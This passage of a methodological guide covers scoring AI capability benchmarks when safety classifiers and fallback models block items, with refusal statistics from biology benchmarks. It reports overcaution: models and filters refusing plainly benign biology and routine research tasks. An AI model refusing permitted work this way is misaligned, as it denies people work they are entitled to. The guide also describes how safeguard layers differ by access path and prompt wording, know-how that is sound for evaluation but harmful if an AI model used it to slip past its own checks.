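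| Subject | Blocked | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 80% to 100% |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 48% to 89% |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 36% to 80% |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 30% to 75% |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0% to 20% |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics together | 0 of 45 | 0% to 8% |

The overall 36% depends on the choice of subjects. Without mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, where nobody would expect a block, the figure would be 57% (43 of 75). The interval doesn't cover this uncertainty. It is also valid only if the questions are a random sample, which the first 15 in a file are not.

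The study emphasizes that school biology had a higher block rate than virology, but offers only weak evidence that the true rates differ. With 15 questions in each subject, chance would produce a gap this wide about one time in ten if the true rates were equal. The evidence that the classifier blocked plainly harmless material is much stronger. The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and another about which senses detect chemicals.

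### Blocks gather where the capability of interest lies

The zero for computer security would mislead anyone planning a test of hacking ability. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* tells users to expect high fallback rates in cybersecurity, where the safeguards target work such as building exploits. They evidently don't target exam questions about security concepts. A tester therefore needs block rates by type of task as well as by subject.

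Protein design shows the same pattern in more detail. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 141 prompts for *RefusalBench*, in 47 sets of three. The prompts in each set ask for the same kind of design work on different proteins. The benign version uses a human protein with no security flags, the borderline version uses a protein from a dangerous or high-priority pathogen, and the dual-use version uses a protein from a toxin or a tightly controlled pathogen. In May 2026 they sent every prompt five times to each of 19 models, and a panel of other AI models classified the replies. Their *strict refusal* rate counts replies that decline or sidestep the task, whether a filter or the model was responsible.

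Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6. Anthropic's four models together refused 44% of the benign prompts, 93% of the borderline ones and all of the dual-use ones. Even among benign prompts, their refusal rate ranged from 10% for predicting a protein's structure to 84% for designing an enzyme. A test of design ability that used these prompts would lose most of its design tasks to refusals, but few of its prediction tasks.

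Agents doing longer biology tasks are blocked in similar ways. LatchBio, a company that makes data-analysis software for biologists, tested Fable 5.1 in 10,552 runs on its own benchmarks. On one of them, TxBench-PP, the model answered only 7 of 100 tasks, and it completed none of the long tasks without a refusal. Pathogen work was almost always refused. Some interpretation of human genomes was also refused, such as judging how a person's variants affect their response to a drug. Questions about zebrafish and mice were never refused, nor was simple counting of genetic differences.

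Refusals seem to depend on wording as well as danger. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) contains 61 routine research tasks and 46 tasks that conceal a hazard. According to LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, 16 combinations of model and agent software refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused a larger share of the routine tasks. Those tasks were full of terms such as "pathogen", while the hazardous tasks were written to avoid obvious warning words.

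Classifiers that anyone can download also flag legitimate work. In LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, Llama Guard 4 flagged 22 of 40 legitimate tasks. The tasks that the tested classifiers flagged most often, including an Ebola diagnostic test and work on malaria control, named a well-known disease or hazard. Anthropic's and OpenAI's private classifiers may work differently, but both companies face the same difficulty in telling legitimate work from dangerous work.

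A test of dangerous biology will usually lose more items to filters than a general science test, because it contains both the sensitive tasks and the vocabulary that filters react to. The items it loses will be the ones closest to the capability being tested, so the blocked items are not a random sample of the test.

### Why measurements of the same model disagree

Weidener and colleagues found that Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5% of their benign prompts, while Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, found that it refused about 2% or less of theirs. They tested 52 models on 542 prompts written by biology specialists, running each prompt ten times. Of these, 398 are high-risk requests that a model should refuse for ordinary users and 144 are benign. Most models answered more than 98% of the benign prompts, but Claude Opus 4.7 refused 21% of them, compared with 77% in *RefusalBench*.

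The choice of prompts probably explains much of the difference for Opus 4.7. The benign *BioTIER* prompts tend to be short and conceptual, whereas the *RefusalBench* ones ask for a design protocol. That explanation works less well for Kimi K2.6, which refused fewer than 30% of *BioTIER*'s high-risk prompts but 95% of the dual-use ones in *RefusalBench*. Kimi's weights are downloadable and many companies host the model, so the two research teams may have used services with different filters. They also gave the model different instructions and used different grading methods.

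The agent software can change the refusal rate even when the tasks stay the same. On LatchBio's SpatialBench-Verified, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time with an agent program called Pi and 16.8% with Claude Code. Opus 5 refused more often with Claude Code than with Pi on every benchmark outside biosecurity. One possible reason is that the two programs give the model different material for the same task. According to Anthropic's help page, its classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results.

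The researchers also have interests that could affect which prompts they choose. Weidener and colleagues work for Applied Scientific Intelligence, and their paper is about the needs of automated protein design. LatchBio's customers are biologists, who suffer from over-blocking. Both companies have reason to choose prompts that expose it. Marshall and colleagues work for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that wants strong safeguards. Several AI firms helped pay for their benchmark's development, though according to the paper the funders had no part in the work. These interests don't make the counts wrong, but they are a reason to read the prompts. This is easiest with *RefusalBench*, because its 141 main prompts and its code are public.

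### Which layer stopped the request

Providers' codes usually separate blocks from model refusals but rarely show which part of the safeguards caused a block. LatchBio complains that closed providers merge everything into one API-level block.

Even counting API blocks separately from model refusals is useful. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, GPT-5.5's API blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself declined only 4%. Lifting the API filter would therefore have recovered many more tasks than removing the model's trained refusals. It might not have recovered the whole 40%, because the model might have declined some of the blocked tasks if they had reached it.

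Without the codes, a tester has to infer from patterns which layer was responsible. Weidener and colleagues calculated that the odds of a refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others, after allowing for task type and risk level. The 95% interval is wide, from 5.7 to 77.6, because only four of the 18 models in that calculation were Anthropic's. The researchers attribute the effect to the access path, meaning everything Anthropic's service adds or enforces, and not to the model weights alone.

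One of their reasons is that 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals carried the same label, "safety policy". This is weaker evidence than it looks, because their procedure automatically gave that label to replies that came back as filtered. Better evidence comes from a smaller experiment in which they tried four system prompts on five models. The refusal rates of the two Anthropic models varied by no more than 6.7 percentage points, while those of the other three varied by 27 to 87 points. Telling the Anthropic models that the user was an accredited researcher did not get any borderline or dual-use prompts through. A filter outside the model would behave like this, but so could a model trained very firmly to refuse. Weidener and colleagues accept that settling the question requires data that separate the two. Their explanation also covers only Anthropic, so it does not account for Kimi K2.6's 94.6%,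 the highest rate of all.

Researchers who run their own filter in front of a model can more easily tell its blocks from the model's own refusals, because they know exactly what text the filter returns. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) point out in *0%, 45%, or 99%* that the totals credited to filters in published safety results still tend to include the model's refusals. They themselves count every empty reply as a refusal, to allow for filtering by the provider. Marshall and colleagues do the same when they can recover neither an answer nor any reasoning. This is reasonable in a study of what users can obtain, but in a capability test it could count a software fault as a refusal, as with the empty Gemini replies that users reported, so empty replies need their own category.

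Most refusals on LatchBio's biosecurity tests came almost instantly, which suggests that an input classifier blocked the prompts. On LatchBio's other tests, most refusals came after the model had started work. The section on cut-off responses discusses that problem.

### How quickly a rate goes out of date

Anthropic released the retrained biology classifier for Fable 5 on its own platforms on August 6, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services to follow. In the meantime, two testers using the same model on the same day could face different filters depending on the platform. The fallback model for biology also changed from Opus 4.8 to the newer Opus 5.

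Anthropic reported an 85% fall in biology fallbacks, but it measured that fall on its own mix of traffic, so the figure can't be used to update the 43 blocks in the June study. The new classifier is meant to let educational questions through while still stopping virology and molecular design, so the block rate should have fallen much further for school biology than for advanced virology. Such a change lowers the average rate but leaves the remaining blocks even more concentrated in the subjects that a test of dangerous capability covers.

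Other providers' safeguards change too, often without an announcement. On July 2, 2026, Marshall and colleagues repeated their test on four models that they had first run only weeks earlier, with the same prompts and grading:

| Model | High-risk prompts refused, first run | On July 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |

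The share of Gemini's refusals that came from the API rose from none in the first run to almost all in July. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* cites these shifts as evidence that developers keep modifying their safeguards, and SecureBio now runs a public tracker. Over the same period, the rates on benign prompts moved by only about two points, so a tester who monitored only benign questions would have missed a 28-point change in Gemini's filtering.

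Refusal rates also change between versions of a model. On *RefusalBench*'s benign prompts, the rate rose from 33% for Opus 4.6 to 77% for Opus 4.7. Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench* leaderboard lists 57% for Opus 4.8, tested on May 29. By then, the company had replaced two of the three models that graded the replies because they had become unavailable, so part of the fall may come from the change of graders. Testers who save the replies can regrade old and new results with the same panel.

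Block rates may also differ between customers. Anthropic says in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* that it is starting to consider "account trust signals", so a university with a long record of biology work might see fewer blocks than a new account sending the same prompts.

The most recent of these measurements on harmless biology is LatchBio's, for Fable 5.1, and Fable 5.2 has since come out. Some newer figures for other models measure something else. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) says that Beam refused 64.6% of *BioTIER*'s high-risk prompts, which does not show how often it refuses harmless requests.

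### A design for measuring block rates

Testers can count how many items were blocked in each subject of their own test, and no published rate can replace that count. A separate small study is worthwhile before an expensive test, to estimate how many items are likely to be lost, and afterwards, to find out whether the filters blocked items because they were dangerous or only because of their subject.

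The study should divide prompts by subject and type of task, and draw them at random from the material the test will use. Fifteen prompts per group is too few. When the true block rate is near 50%, the uncertainty is about 23 percentage points either way with 15 prompts, 13 with 50, and 10 with 100.

Each group of sensitive prompts needs a benign control group that matches it in format and, as far as possible, vocabulary, as in the sets of three in *RefusalBench*. A group of prompts from an unrelated subject, such as mathematics, will reveal faults in the script. The tester should also send every prompt to a model with lighter safeguards through the same program, as the June study did with Opus 4.8.

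Repeating a prompt shows whether a block is consistent, but adds less information than sending a new prompt. *RefusalBench* reports a benign refusal rate of 76.6% for Opus 4.7, with an interval from 70.8% to 81.6%. That interval is calculated as if the 235 replies were independent, although they came from 47 prompts sent five times each. If a filter always treats the same prompt the same way, the effective sample size is 47, and the interval widens to between 62.8% and 86.4%. With a limited budget, more prompts are therefore better than more repeats. Spreading the repeats over several days also helps, since repeats sent within a few minutes cannot reveal a change in the classifier.

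Testers should send the same prompts on the same days through at least two access paths, such as the provider's own API and a cloud reseller. Comparing the results prompt by prompt is more sensitive than comparing overall block rates. Suppose one path blocks eight prompts that the other allows, and the other blocks none that the first allows. If both paths had the same filter and the differences were random, a split this one-sided would occur less than 1% of the time, however many prompts they treated alike.

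Six groups of 50 prompts, sent three times over two paths, come to 1,800 requests for each model. For every group and path, the tester should report the number of prompts, separate counts of blocks, model refusals and empty replies, the interval, and the dates of the first and last request. If the main test lasts for weeks, the tester should resend a fixed subset at the end, including prompts from the sensitive groups, to check whether the filters have changed.

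## Scoring a test when some answers are missing

After counting the blocks in each subject, testers still have to score an incomplete set of answers. A blocked item is much like a skipped survey question, because the model would have given some answer but the tester does not have it. Statisticians call this missing data, and much of what they have learned about it from surveys and medical trials also applies to AI tests.

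### Three scores and a range

Take a test with *N* items, of which the safeguards block *m*. The tested model gets *c* of the other items right, and the fallback, if there is one, gets *f* of the blocked items right. In these terms, the three scores defined earlier are

answered-only score = c / (N − m)

blocks-as-failures score = c / N

blended score = (c + f) / N

According to UK AISI's documentation for Inspect, the interface returns a block if every fallback also declines. The blended score then counts that item as wrong.

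Estimating what the underlying model can do from any of the three scores requires an assumption about the *m* blocked items. A tester who uses the blocks-as-failures score assumes that the model would have failed all of them. Using the answered-only score means assuming that it would have solved them at the same rate as the rest, and using the blended score means assuming that it would have solved exactly as many as the fallback did.

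The alternative is to report a range. The model would have solved somewhere between none and all of the blocked items, so its score on the full test must lie between

c / N and (c + m) / N

These bounds hold regardless of which items the filter blocked or why, but they assume that the remaining answers are the model's own and that no invisible limit weakened them. The width of the range is m / N, the share of items blocked. A longer test of the same kind has a smaller sampling error, but its range is just as wide. The tester can narrow the range without further assumptions only by getting more items past the filter.

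### Two results for Claude Fable 5.1

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) covers two tests, one with most of its tasks blocked and one with few blocked. Vals AI, a company that runs public and private benchmarks, tested the model when it was released on September 1, 2026. Refusals were still frequent on tasks close to biology and cybersecurity, so the company used Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks. It also published scores that count every task with fallback help as a failure. A reader can work out the counts from the two percentages.

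SRE Bench is named after site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running. Fallbacks helped with 195 of its 262 tasks. The blended score was 22.90% (60 tasks), and the score with blocks counted as failures was 10.69% (28 tasks). Fable 5.1 therefore passed 28 of the 67 tasks it did alone. The same arithmetic works for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work.

| | SRE Bench | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
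|---|---|---|
| Tasks with fallback help | 195 of 262 (74.4%) | 23 of 267 (8.6%) |
| Blocks-as-failures score | 28 of 262 (10.7%) | 211 of 267 (79.0%) |
| Blended score | 60 of 262 (22.9%) | 227 of 267 (85.0%) |
| Answered-only score | 28 of 67 (41.8%) | 211 of 244 (86.5%) |
| Passes among assisted tasks | 32 of 195 (16.4%) | 16 of 23 (69.6%) |
| Bounds for the underlying model | 10.7% to 85.1% | 79.0% to 87.6% |

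On SRE Bench, the choice of rule changes the score by a factor of four. The range from 10.7% to 85.1% is so wide that we can infer very little from the test about the underlying model, which could be poor at this work or excellent. The standard error next to the 22.90% is only 2.6 points because it covers only the sampling error for 262 tasks, √(0.229 × 0.771 / 262). It doesn't include the 74 points of uncertainty about what Fable 5.1 would have done on the blocked tasks.

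The three scores for Terminal-Bench 2.1 are much closer together, with a range of 8.6 points. Any of them shows roughly how good the model is at command-line work, but a difference of that size could still change the order of models near the top of a leaderboard.

Counting assisted tasks as failures lowered scores even on legal tests, from 55.29% to 54.33% on Legal Research Bench and from 6.67% to 5.83% on a benchmark from the legal software company Harvey. The second drop is less than one percentage point, but it removes about an eighth of the model's passes.

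The amount of help in an "assisted" task varies, and in agent tests the block often comes after the model has done part of the work. Digital Applied (2026), summarising Anthropic's system card for the original Fable 5, reports that 20.9% of its Terminal-Bench trials fell back to Opus 4.8 part way through. For example, Fable 5.1 might spend 40 steps tracing a fault in a service before a classifier blocks the next step and Opus 5 writes the repair. The blended score gives Fable 5.1 full credit for the task and the blocks-as-failures score gives it none, although it did most of the work. The bounds remain valid because they treat the task as unknown, but the 32 assisted passes on SRE Bench are not a clean measurement of the Opus models.

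### The Fable 5 scores of June 2026

Evaluators first met this problem on a large scale with the original Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026, and had little time to agree on a policy. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Capabilities*, a commentary written that month, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw the model after three days because of a jailbreak. The research group Epoch AI had not finished its benchmarks by then. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, had declined to run its private test because of Anthropic's data retention rules.

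The published scores were calculated under different rules. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company let Opus 4.8 answer whatever Fable 5 refused, and that this mainly affected four tests. One was GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% on it with the fallback and 55.56% when blocks counted as failures, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article about the episode. The higher score ranked it second, and the lower one ranked it 94th.

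A reader can estimate from the two scores how many questions the filters blocked. Opus 4.8's correct answers account for the 37.6-point difference between the scores, so Fable 5's safeguards must have blocked at least 37.6% of the questions. They cannot have blocked more than 44.4%, because Fable 5 got 55.56% of all the questions right. Fable 5 was therefore right on at least 89% of the questions it answered. Anthropic's own figure for GPQA Diamond is 94%, according to the June commentary. The 55.56% score accurately records what a customer without a fallback would have received, but it is almost useless as a measure of how much science the model knows.

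The same rule change lowered Vals AI's overall index only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%, so someone who checked just the index would have concluded that refusals did not matter.

Artificial Analysis, another independent testing firm, evaluated Fable 5 before its launch and published only blended scores. Fable 5 came first in the firm's Intelligence Index with 64.9 points, but Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of the tasks, most of them science questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Fable 5 scored 53% after refusing 9% of the questions, so Opus 4.8 contributed at most 9 of those 53 points. The firm's later comparison did mention the fallback in the model's label. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* cites 61 points for Opus 5 and 60 for Fable 5 "with fallback", on a version of the index with nine tests instead of ten. If a fallback model still answered close to 8% of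 the tasks for Fable 5, a one-point difference is too small to show which underlying model is better.

#### Agents' Last Exam

The figures for Agents' Last Exam need more care. This University of California, Berkeley benchmark consists of long professional tasks, such as simulating how plastic fills a mould or transcribing an orchestral recording. Its organisers ran Fable 5 in Claude Code, which switches to Opus 4.8 automatically and records the switch only in a separate log entry. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. It gives pass rates of 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 did alone, 17.6% for tasks diverted to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% for the two groups combined.

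These four numbers do not fit together. The combined rate has to be an average of the other two, weighted by the share of diverted tasks *w*:

22.0 = (1 − w) × 22.8 + w × 17.6

This gives w = 0.8 / 5.2, or about 15%. Rounding could put w anywhere from 13% to 17%, but nowhere near 35%. If 35% of the tasks had gone to Opus 4.8, the combined rate would have been 21.0%.

The benchmark's own paper, *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), confirms the 22.0% for Fable 5 in Claude Code. It also lists 24.0% for GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex and 15.8% for Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. Its main results table does not break down the 22.0% by which model did the work, so the table does not show which of the other figures is wrong. Perhaps the 35% counts every task with at least one refusal, and the 17.6% covers a smaller group in which Opus 4.8 took over permanently. Until someone publishes the counts,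 the only Fable 5 figure that is safe to quote is the 22.0%, which is a blended score.

Sun and colleagues also compare Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 by subject. They find that the two models do well and badly in much the same fields, and suggest that this reflects the models' intrinsic abilities and their training. But if science tasks were the ones that fell back to Opus 4.8, as DeepLearning.AI reports, then some of the science results attributed to Fable 5 came from a different model.

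#### ProgramBench

ProgramBench, the extreme case, asks a model to reconstruct a program's source code from the compiled version, a skill also useful for finding security flaws. Fable 5 probably ranked first because the ranking credited it with answers that Opus 4.8 had written, though Machine Heart's *How Fable 5 Refused All 200 Questions Yet Still Ranked First* treats the result as a paradox.

When the filters block everything, *m* equals *N* and *c* is zero. The answered-only score is then zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The blocks-as-failures score is 0%, the bounds run from 0% to 100%, and the blended score is the fallback's score. In this case the underlying model's score is known, because Mythos 5 is the same model without the blocks. Anthropic's results, as quoted in the June commentary, were 84% to 93% for Mythos 5 and 79% to 88% for Opus 4.8. A blended score would have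 come within about five points of the underlying model's only because Opus 4.8 is nearly as good at this task, and it would have contained no information about Fable 5.

#### After the re-release

Fable 5 later returned with additional safeguards, and the data company Mercor repeated its tests. In June, Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) had reported a score of 65.5% on its software engineering benchmark. The new version scored 54.8%, according to Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*. Nearly all of the loss came from one half of the test, in which the model diagnoses faults from a running system's logs and measurements. The score on that half fell from 69.67% to 50.33%, while the score on the other half, which covers connecting software components, fell by two points. On APEX-Agents, which covers law, banking and consulting, the model solved 243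 of 480 tasks, down from 246.

Mercor attributes the lost points to the safeguards, but also writes that the new version "seems to struggle with diagnosis", which a reader could easily take as a statement about skill. More likely, the filters react to the material in diagnostic tasks. That would also fit the very high fallback rate on SRE Bench, another test about keeping systems running.

### Why the items are missing

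To say anything more precise than the bounds, a tester has to assume something about why the items are missing. Statisticians distinguish three situations.

Items are *missing completely at random* if the reason they are missing is unrelated to their content, as when a faulty connection loses every tenth reply. The answered items are then a fair sample of the test, so the answered-only score is a good estimate of the full score.

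Items are *missing at random* if blocks depend only on things the tester knows about each item, such as its subject. The name is misleading, because the filter may follow strict rules. It means that among items with the same known features *x*, the model would do equally well on the blocked and the answered ones:

P(solved | x, blocked) = P(solved | x, answered)

The tester can then calculate an answered-only score in each subject *s* and weight it by the subject's share of the whole test:

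estimated score = Σ (N(s) / N) × c(s) / (N(s) − m(s))

For instance, a test might have 50 mathematics questions and 50 biology questions. The model answers all the mathematics questions and gets 40 right. The filters block 40 biology questions, and the model gets 5 of the other 10 right. The plain answered-only score is 45 out of 60, or 75%, and mostly reflects mathematics. The weighted estimate is half of 80% plus half of 50%, or 65%, but it depends heavily on ten biology questions. If the filters had blocked all 50, the formula would divide by zero, and no weighting could make up for the missing biology results.

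Items are *missing not at random* if blocking is still related to success after the tester has accounted for everything known. Testers have good reason to expect this with safety filters.

Testers can use only coarse categories. Fable 5's filters, for example, target exploit-building but let through exam questions about computer security. An estimate for all of "cybersecurity" based on the answered items would therefore mostly reflect performance on the exam questions.

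Output classifiers make the problem worse because they react to what the model writes. A classifier can stop a model that understands the task and begins a working exploit, while a model that misunderstands the task may write harmless nonsense and finish the run as a failure. Runs that would have succeeded are then more likely to go missing than runs that fail, so the answered-only score is too low.

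Long tasks create the opposite error. Each additional step could be blocked, so the runs that finish without a block tend to be short. If short tasks are also easier, the score on answered tasks alone is too high. Both effects may be present in SRE Bench, and readers can't tell from the published figures which is larger.

The pass rate on SRE Bench was 41.8% on the 67 unassisted tasks and 16.4% on the 195 blocked tasks, where other models did some or most of the work. The blocked tasks may have been harder, or the lower rate may reflect the other models' work. A tester could separate the two explanations by running Opus 5 alone on all 262 tasks. If it did much worse on the 195 blocked tasks than on the other 67, the blocked tasks probably are harder.

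### Comparing models on the same items

Testers often care less about a model's exact score than about whether it beats another model. In that case, they can drop every item on which any model's answer was blocked and compare the models on the remaining items. The comparison holds for those items whatever the blocked answers would have been. It is also fairer than comparing one model's score on only the items it answered with another's score on the full test, because those scores come from different sets of items.

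The organisers of Agents' Last Exam made a comparison along these lines. On the tasks that Fable 5 did alone, DeepLearning.AI gives 22.8% for Fable 5, 23.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 scored 24.0% on the whole test, so if its 23.8% does refer to the same tasks, the tasks that Fable 5 lost were about as hard for GPT-5.5 as the others. Opus 4.8's score was the same on both sets. This is some evidence that the blocks on this test were not concentrated among the easiest or hardest tasks. The gap between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 is weak evidence that GPT-5.5 is better, because one percentage point on a public set of about 150 tasks is only one or two tasks.

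A tester can extend the ranking from the shared items to the whole test only by assuming that the gap between the models is the same on the blocked items. This assumption is weaker than assuming equal difficulty, because blocked tasks may be harder for every model without changing the gap. It fails if one model is particularly strong in the blocked subject. The filters on Fable 5 cover cybersecurity and biology because Anthropic considers the model unusually capable there, so a comparison on the unblocked items could leave out its largest advantages.

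The shared set also shrinks with each safeguarded model added to the comparison. Comparing Fable 5.1 with an unfiltered model would leave only 67 SRE Bench tasks. The standard error of Fable 5.1's score on those tasks is about 6 points, more than twice that on the full test. If a second model's filters blocked a different group of tasks, too few might remain to rank the models.

### Filling in the blocked items

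A tester who needs an estimate for the whole test can fill in, or *impute*, the missing results from related evidence. The simplest evidence is how the fallback model did on the blocked tasks. If the tester assumes that the tested model would have solved at least as many of them, the blended score becomes a lower bound. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, this assumption narrows the range for Fable 5.1 from 79.0–87.6% to 85.0–87.6%, which is precise enough for almost any use. On SRE Bench, the range is still 22.9–85.1%.

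The assumption seems safe when the fallback model is weaker, as it normally is. It is less safe when the fallback is Opus 5, which scored one point higher than the original Fable 5 in Artificial Analysis's later comparison. It is also less safe in mixed runs, where a pass may have depended on both models' work.

Results from an unblocked reference model can give a more specific estimate. They show how hard the answered tasks and the blocked tasks are, and the evaluator assumes that the tested model has the same advantage over the reference model in both groups. A convenient measure of this advantage is the ratio of the two models' odds of success (passes divided by failures).

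Suppose a tester runs Opus 5 alone on SRE Bench, and it passes 20 of the 67 tasks that Fable 5.1 completed and 32 of the 195 that the safeguards blocked. (The figures for Opus 5 are invented.) Fable 5.1 passed 28 of the 67 tasks and failed 39, so its odds of passing are 28/39, or 0.72. Opus 5's odds on the same tasks are 20/47, or 0.43, so Fable 5.1's odds are 1.69 times as high. On the blocked tasks, Opus 5's odds are 32/163, or 0.20. If the same ratio holds there, Fable 5.1's estimated odds are 0.33, which is a pass rate of about 25%. It would then have passed about 49 of the 195 blocked tasks, for a total of 77 out of 262, or 29%.

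That is well below the answered-only score of 41.8%, because the estimate accounts for the blocked tasks being harder for Opus 5. With several reference models, the tester can estimate each task's difficulty separately. But every version of the method assumes that performance on the answered tasks predicts performance on the blocked ones. The method would therefore miss a model that was ordinary at general engineering but exceptional at exploits, which is what a safety evaluator is looking for. This makes imputed scores better suited to comparing products than to ruling out a danger.

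A tester also should not record the 49 passes as observed results. A standard remedy is to fill in the missing results at random many times, using the estimated probabilities, and report how much the total varies. This accounts for chance and, if the tester also varies the estimated probabilities, for uncertainty in those estimates. It does not account for the possibility that the main assumption is wrong.

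It helps to ask how well the model would have to do on the blocked tasks to change a decision. Suppose a company has promised extra precautions for any model that can pass half of SRE Bench, which is 131 tasks. Fable 5.1 passed 28 alone, so it would need to pass 103 of the 195 blocked tasks, or 53%. It passed 42% of the tasks it did alone, so a careful reader would not assume it falls below the company's threshold, even though its published score is 22.9%. Experts who know the tasks can argue about whether 53% is plausible, which is much more useful than arguing about which formula to apply.

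### Which score belongs in the headline

*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Capabilities* argues for reporting what users experience. If the service hands a question to Opus 4.8, it argues, "that counts", because this is the model as Anthropic presents it. The argument is strong for a buyer, who cannot purchase the underlying model and will receive the fallback's answers. Scores that include those answers also reward a provider for choosing a good fallback and for blocking less, both of which customers care about.

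A leaderboard entry carries a model's name, and readers use it to judge that model. ProgramBench shows that this can mislead them. A blended score can also rise when the tested model hasn't changed. When Anthropic replaced Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 as the biology fallback in August, that change alone could have raised a blended biology score for Fable 5. A low blended or blocks-as-failures score is dangerous for anyone who needs to know about the underlying model, because it looks reassuring.

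*Claude's Benchmark Problems* is more pessimistic. It argues that Anthropic's safeguards have made it impossible to measure Fable 5's capabilities directly, because a score without them would describe a model the public cannot reach, and a score with them goes out of date as soon as Anthropic adjusts a filter. Mercor's repeated test supports the last point. But a score without safeguards is still useful for estimating what a thief could do with the weights, and it is too strong to say that direct measurement is impossible. An outside tester could learn nothing about Fable 5 from ProgramBench, but on Terminal-Bench 2.1 the range for its successor is less than nine points wide. How much a tester can learn depends on the share of items blocked, which varies greatly between tests.

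The headline score should match the claim the evaluator wants to make. For a ranking of products, the blended score is best, provided that the test uses the fallback customers would have and the entry is labelled "with fallback". For customers who leave fallbacks off, the score that counts blocks as failures is best. For a claim about capability, the evaluator should report the bounds first, and may add an imputed estimate with its assumption stated beside it. The answered-only score is a poor headline for any of these purposes unless very few items are missing, because a provider could raise it by blocking tasks its model does badly on.

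The share of blocked items belongs next to whichever score comes first. The June commentary called for this percentage on every benchmark, and for separate Fable 5 and Mythos 5 scores. Only Anthropic and its approved partners could supply the Mythos 5 scores, but any tester with proper logs can calculate the percentage.

### What a report should disclose

For SRE Bench, one sentence could hold the essentials: "Fable 5.1 passed 28 of the 67 tasks it completed alone; fallbacks assisted with the other 195 and 32 of those passed, so the underlying model's score lies between 10.7% and 85.1%." A full report should add the following:

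- the values of *N*, *m*, *c* and *f* for each subject as well as for the whole test
- the rule behind the headline score, with the scores under the other two rules
- the treatment of model refusals, empty replies and items that every fallback declined
- the exact tested model and fallback models, the access path, and whether fallbacks were switched on by the tester or by the service
- for agent tasks, the number of assisted tasks in which the tested model did some of the work, and how far it had got
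- the number of retries after a block
- the dates of the runs and any known change to the safeguards during or after them
- the version of the test, because benchmarks change too (Snorkel AI, which helped fund Agents' Last Exam, lists 122 tasks for version 1.1, while the June paper describes a public set of about 150)
- what the error bars cover, and a plain statement if they leave out the blocked items
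- the assumption behind any imputed score, and the result under at least one different assumption
- the result for every item, with a code in place of the text if the items are secret, so that others can compare models on the items they share

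## Handling responses that are cut off part way

The scoring bounds treat every blocked task as a complete unknown, no matter how far the model got before the classifier stopped it. Testers can often learn more from the partial response. Either an output classifier or a token limit can cut a response short. The classifier reacts to content, so it mostly interrupts work on sensitive subjects, while the token limit stops any response that grows too long. The provider's stop code usually shows which one ended a run.

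### What survives a block

Streaming is better for studying interrupted answers because the text received before the block stays in the tester's log. When a fallback replaces an answer that was not streamed, Anthropic drops the partial text, but the list of attempts still includes the number of tokens the first model wrote.

Even with streaming, the first model's last command in an agent run can disappear from the conversation. Anthropic tells developers to drop any call that model made to their own tools before the handover, and to do this before the next turn.

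Anthropic's advice to discard partial output makes sense for a product, where running half a program could do damage. An evaluator should keep the partial output but never execute an unfinished command. If an agent had found the flaw in a program before the classifier stopped it, the model can find that flaw. The block isn't evidence that the exploit would have worked, though, because classifiers also stop harmless text.

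A cut-off response often contains little worth keeping. LatchBio looked at runs of Fable 5.1 that a block interrupted during the analysis. In the median run, the model had produced about 1,900 output tokens and 500 reasoning tokens, and had executed four commands. In 40% of these runs it had opened an .h5ad file, a common format for data on individual cells. The model had therefore typically looked at the data and done little else, which would earn few marks on most analysis tasks.

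### Why long tasks suffer most

The 45% risk given earlier for a 60-step task comes from a general formula. If each step has an independent probability *h* of triggering a block, the chance of at least one block in *n* steps is

1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

With a 1% risk at each of 100 steps, this comes to 63%. The table shows how quickly the chance grows with length. All of these figures are hypothetical examples.

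| Risk per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% |

Suppose a model can solve 80% of 10-step tasks and 60% of 100-step tasks. If a filter has a 1% chance of blocking the model at each step, and every block counts as a failure, the model scores about 72% on the short tasks and 22% on the long ones. Most of that drop comes from the filter, but a reader would conclude that the model is much worse at long tasks than it is.

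Real blocks are probably less evenly spread. With a constant 1% risk over 100 steps, half of the interrupted runs would get past step 38. LatchBio's median of four commands suggests either a much higher risk per step or a risk concentrated at the start, when the model first reads the data. A tester can tell which by dividing the number of runs blocked at each step by the number that reached it. A peak at the step where the model opens a file would suggest that the file's contents triggered the block.

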